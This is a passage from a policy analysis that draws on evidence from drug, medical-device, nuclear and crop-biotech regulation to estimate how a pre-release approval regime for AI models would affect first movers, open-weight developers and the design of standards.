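| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between the first period and 1966–70, research became less productive in both countries, but especially in the United States:

United States: 0.232 ÷ 0.039 ≈ 5.9

Britain: 0.408 ÷ 0.144 ≈ 2.8

If the British decline reflects the effects of everything except the American law, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug (5.9 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 2.1). More careful calculations gave factors between 1.8 and 2.3, which would make the law responsible for more than a third of the total rise in cost.

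The true effect may be larger, because regulation probably caused part of the British decline too. Britain had tightened its own rules somewhat, and British companies had to meet American requirements to sell in the United States. However, the British figures cover only two years before the American law changed. British productivity fell faster than American productivity after 1970, which is what we would expect if the 1971 requirement had a similar effect.

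American drug companies spent several times as much on research by the early 1970s as they had in the 1950s, but introduced fewer drugs. A strict AI law could likewise slow development while investment kept rising, so funding totals alone would not show the slowdown.

The law also changed where drugs first went on sale. Grabowski and colleagues note that before 1962, American companies mostly launched their discoveries at home first. Afterwards, they increasingly launched them in Britain first, or only there.

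### Whether the lost drugs worked

The FDA first replied to its critics that the missing drugs were unimportant. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. If he was right, the law had worked as Congress intended.

Grabowski and colleagues object that most academic lists of important drugs show a decline. They add that drugs introduced in the previous five years made up 20% of American drug sales in 1961 and 5.5% in 1971. The sales figures are weak evidence, because the law's supporters had complained that advertising could sell drugs that didn't work.

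Peltzman's best test relies on expert opinion instead. The American Medical Association had reviewed most of the new drugs on the market, and he marked as doubtful any that it suspected of being ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. Of the drugs from 1960–62 that it had reviewed, 16 of 80 were doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The later drugs were therefore better on average, but there were far fewer of them. If the association's reviews were representative, the number of good new drugs was:

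1960–62: (111 drugs ÷ 3 years) × 64/80 ≈ 29.6 a year

1964–70: (113 drugs ÷ 7 years) × 85/94 ≈ 14.6 a year

The number of new drugs fell by 56%, and the number of good ones by about 51%. The drop in ineffective drugs therefore explains only a small part of the decline.

Hospitals, which often bought drugs on the advice of expert committees, apparently adopted the drugs of 1960–62 slowly rather than rejecting them as useless. In their first year, these drugs had a much smaller share of hospital sales (5.6%) than of sales elsewhere (14%), which seems to support the FDA, but by the fourth year their share of hospital sales had risen to 11.8%.

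Schmidt later accepted that innovation had declined, but blamed a worldwide shortage of good research opportunities. The comparison with Britain suggests that such a shortage could account for only part of the decline.

### The first device of a kind

The FDA also regulates medical devices, which it divides into three classes. Makers of Class I devices, such as simple tubing, generally only have to register their factories. For most Class II devices, a company must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III covers the riskiest devices and those too new to compare with an existing one, and their makers usually have to provide clinical evidence.

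Stern (2014), in *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty*, examined whether the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device waits longer than those that follow. In the version published in 2017, which covers high-risk heart and blood vessel devices, approval took 7.2 months (34%) longer for the first device than for later ones, which implies average waits of about 28 and 21 months. The extra wait added at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

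The technology does not seem to have caused the delay. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes Stern's example of a defibrillator whose technology was not new, but which waited longer because it needed a new product code. The FDA uses these codes to file each type of device. Approval times were about 40% shorter after the agency published formal guidance on the evidence it wanted. Some of that improvement may have come from experience, since the FDA is most likely to write guidance for devices it already understands.

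Companies with little money were 25% to 52% less common among the pioneers than among the followers. This fits the idea that these companies can't afford to go first, but they may also have had fewer inventions to offer.

Earlier research on drugs had found the opposite, that early entrants were approved faster. Stern's explanation is that drugs are fairly similar to one another and the FDA has decades of practice judging them. Devices vary much more, so the first company often has to help the agency work out how to test its product.

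### Devices moved to lighter rules

The FDA sometimes moves a type of medical device to a less strictly regulated class. Because companies find it hard to predict these decisions, researchers can use them to measure the effect of regulation. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied 12 types that the agency moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including everyday soft contact lenses, and a larger group that it moved from Class II to Class I. He compared them with similar types that stayed in the same class, types reclassified later, and types that treat similar conditions. The groups had followed similar trends for a decade before the change.

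| Outcome | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | at least 140% more | 62% more, but uncertain |
| New companies entering | 600% more | 72% more |
| Price of procedures using the device | no clear change | 32% lower |
| Serious injuries | no clear change, possibly more hospitalisations | 61% to 71% fewer hospitalisations |

The largest increase, 600%, is from a low base. Before the change, one new company entered each Class III device type about every ten years, so the increase means roughly seven new companies a decade. The price result is less certain than the others because Rogers could link only 15 of the Class I device types to medical procedures.

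Lighter rules helped inexperienced companies most. When the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, the companies with the least experience of the agency increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%. Firms in an earlier survey, mostly young companies, put the average cost of satisfying the FDA at $75 million for a Class III device and $24 million for a Class II. An established company can use what it learns from one application on many products.

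Devices became safer when the FDA stopped reviewing them, which Rogers attributes to companies becoming easier to sue. FDA clearance had given the makers of many Class II devices a defence in court, which they lost when their products moved to Class I. Safety improved mainly at large companies, which had more to lose than small ones that could escape large damages through bankruptcy. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, after their makers had already lost the defence, safety did not change.

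The results cannot show what would happen if the FDA relaxed its rules for a brand-new device, because the types it chose for looser rules already had a good safety record. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes injuries more serious unless the type has been in use for at least about 30 years, or about 63 years for a move from Class II to Class I.

Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, are more favourable to strict testing. They used differences between American and European rules to weigh what doctors and patients learn from a trial against its cost and delay. They found the American requirements were close to the best balance, while Europe would have gained from more testing. The two studies are compatible, because a trial is most valuable when nobody knows how well a device works.

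### Rising costs in nuclear construction

American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them, even when the companies repeated a standard design. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) splits the cost of one such design into 61 categories. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. New safety rules contributed, partly by making builders change designs and redo work during construction. There were also ordinary management problems. In a survey of workers at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27% of unproductive time.

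The same study looked more closely at the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the increase came from inspectors and other safety staff interrupting construction, another 30% from research and redesign, and the remaining 40% from workers becoming less productive for other reasons. But the redesign was partly meant to improve safety, and changing rules may have lowered morale and productivity. Regulation could therefore account for well over 30% of the increase, but no one can isolate its share from the available records.

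### What it costs to approve a modified crop

Genetic modification usually means adding a gene from another organism, for example to make maize resist insects. A company that sells such a crop worldwide needs approval from the countries where farmers grow it and those that import it. The best-known cost estimates come from two surveys of the largest developers.

| Survey | Total cost per trait | Regulatory cost | Time to market |
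|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, six developers | $136 million | $35 million (26%) | 13.1 years |
| 2022, four developers | about $115 million | about $43 million (38%) | 16.5 years |

The 2011 figures come from ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* and Ontario Grain Farmer's *Putting a price on plant biotechnology*. For 2022, AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* reports that the total had fallen by $21 million, and AgroPages gives the regulatory share. The regulatory cost in dollars is the total multiplied by that share.

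These companies reported their own costs and would like lighter rules. They also sell in many countries, while Phillips, a Canadian policy professor, found about 50 studies of the cost of complying with the rules in a single market. That cost averaged $7.8 million per trait and ranged from $53,000 to $14.8 million.

Delay may cost more than testing. According to the 2022 survey, the regulatory phase took up 51% of the 16.5 years, or about 8.4 years. For a company that pays 10% a year for capital, a dollar of profit that arrives 8.4 years late is worth about 45 cents:

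1 ÷ 1.1^8.4 ≈ 0.45

This exaggerates the effect if the company can do other necessary work during the regulatory phase. But a large company with other products can survive such a wait much more easily than a university or a start-up can. Four crops (soybeans, maize, cotton and canola) covered more than 98% of the land planted with modified crops in 2019, probably because few others could earn back the expense.

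### Gene editing in Argentina and the United States

Gene editing can change a plant's DNA without leaving a gene from another species in the final product. In 2015 Argentina became the first country to adopt criteria for deciding whether the products of such techniques count as genetically modified. Officials decide case by case, and a final product with no new combination of genetic material is exempt from the rules for genetically modified organisms. Developers can ask for a decision while a product is still being designed, so they know early which rules they will face.

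*Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) compared the products that developers submitted in the first four years with the modified organisms Argentina had approved earlier. Large multinational companies had dominated the earlier group. Most of the new products came from small and medium-sized companies and public research institutions, and they covered a wider range of species and traits. They also seemed to be moving from laboratory to market faster.

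The exemption probably helped, but the study cannot show how much, because gene editing is cheaper and easier than older methods and small developers might have adopted it under any rules. The study also compares early-stage products, some of them only designs, with products that had completed the approval process, and many of the small companies' ideas may never reach farmers. Whelan and colleagues are not entirely independent, because two of them worked for the government directorate that applies the rules.

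Lema (2023) later gave more direct evidence in slides on a group of small biotechnology firms. Most of the firms started after the local or regional rules took effect, or because of them, and few failed. But European and Chinese policies still influenced which products they developed. A national exemption is worth less to a company that wants to export to countries with stricter rules.

The United States tried something similar in 2020, when a Department of Agriculture rule exempted plants with certain genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Developers could decide for themselves whether a plant qualified. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck down the whole rule because the department had not properly justified the exemptions. The department went back to its older rules, which depend mainly on whether a modified plant might be a pest to other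 plants. The ruling ended the automatic exemption developers had relied on, but it did not bring every gene-edited plant under strict regulation, because many had escaped full review under the older rules too.

### The first mover's burden in AI

A government that reviewed AI models before release would probably take longer to review the first model with a new ability, because it would still be working out how to test that ability. The added delay would depend on how long reviews normally took. If the first review took 34% longer, the figure from Stern's study, a 30-day review would take 40 days, and the extra ten days would hardly matter.

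A delay as long as the one for devices could erase a leading AI developer's head start. Suppose an open-weight developer matches the leader's closed model five months later, and both models need approval. If the leader's review took 7.2 months longer, the open model would come out about two months before the closed one. In practice the government might make the second developer wait until it had finished reviewing the first model, but the leader would still lose most of its advantage.

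A lack of money seems to keep small companies from going first with medical devices. This problem is less relevant to Anthropic or OpenAI, which can afford to wait, but it could matter more to independent open developers. If one of them were the first to seek approval to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities, the government would have no established way to judge what people might do with modified copies. Earlier approval of a closed model with the same abilities would help only a little, because that decision might have relied on account checks and filters.

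### Clear standards

Developers could plan around a published test, and Stern's 40% figure suggests that clear guidance might shorten a review considerably. The test in the June 2026 executive order is classified, so it offers less of this benefit.

Regulators would need to replace standards for AI much more often than those for medical devices. The FDA can use the same guidance on a type of heart valve for years, but AI models soon learn to pass most tests. Developers can also train a model to do well on a published test without making it safer. A government could reduce this problem by publishing the abilities it is worried about and the results it requires, while keeping the exact questions secret.

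Frequent rule changes can also force companies to redo work, as they did in nuclear construction. Training a frontier model takes months, whereas building a nuclear plant can take a decade, so a regulator could fix the requirements for each model when training begins and apply any new ones to the next model. It would need an exception for unforeseen dangers.

Rogers's results support lighter rules only for products whose dangers are well understood, and no type of AI model has been in use for anywhere near 30 years. The threshold is specific to medical devices, but the reasoning suggests relaxing the rules first for models well behind the frontier, which would help most open developers. His findings on liability are less encouraging for open models. Lawsuits seem to make companies more careful when they have assets to lose, and many developers that give models away have few assets. Rogers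 proposes that small device makers carry liability insurance, but an insurer would struggle to price coverage for an open model that anyone can modify.

### Exempting a substitute

Argentina's experience suggests that many small developers will appear when a government exempts a cheap technology from expensive rules. The AI Act's open-source exemption is unlikely to have as large an effect, because it spares developers only some paperwork. Exempting open models from a long approval process would help their developers far more, because new open models could reach customers while closed ones waited for approval.

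Even a valuable exemption might not attract many new frontier developers, because a small laboratory can afford to edit a plant's genes but not to train a frontier model. The exemption would probably attract many more developers who modify other people's models, the closest equivalent to Argentina's small companies.

Large companies can use an exemption too. Multinational seed companies can edit genes, and OpenAI already publishes some open-weight models. Small developers' share in the first four years of Argentina's exemption may therefore be higher than their long-run share.

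The reasons for the exemptions also differ. Argentina and the United States exempted some edited plants because conventional breeding could have produced similar ones, so they had little reason to expect extra danger. Publishing a model's weights does not make it safer than a closed model with the same abilities, and it removes some safeguards. A government would need another justification to exempt open models, such as more competition or easier outside research. An American court could strike down the exemption if the government did not explain it properly, as happened with gene-edited crops. Investors in an open developer would have to consider that risk, particularly if the company could not afford the full review.
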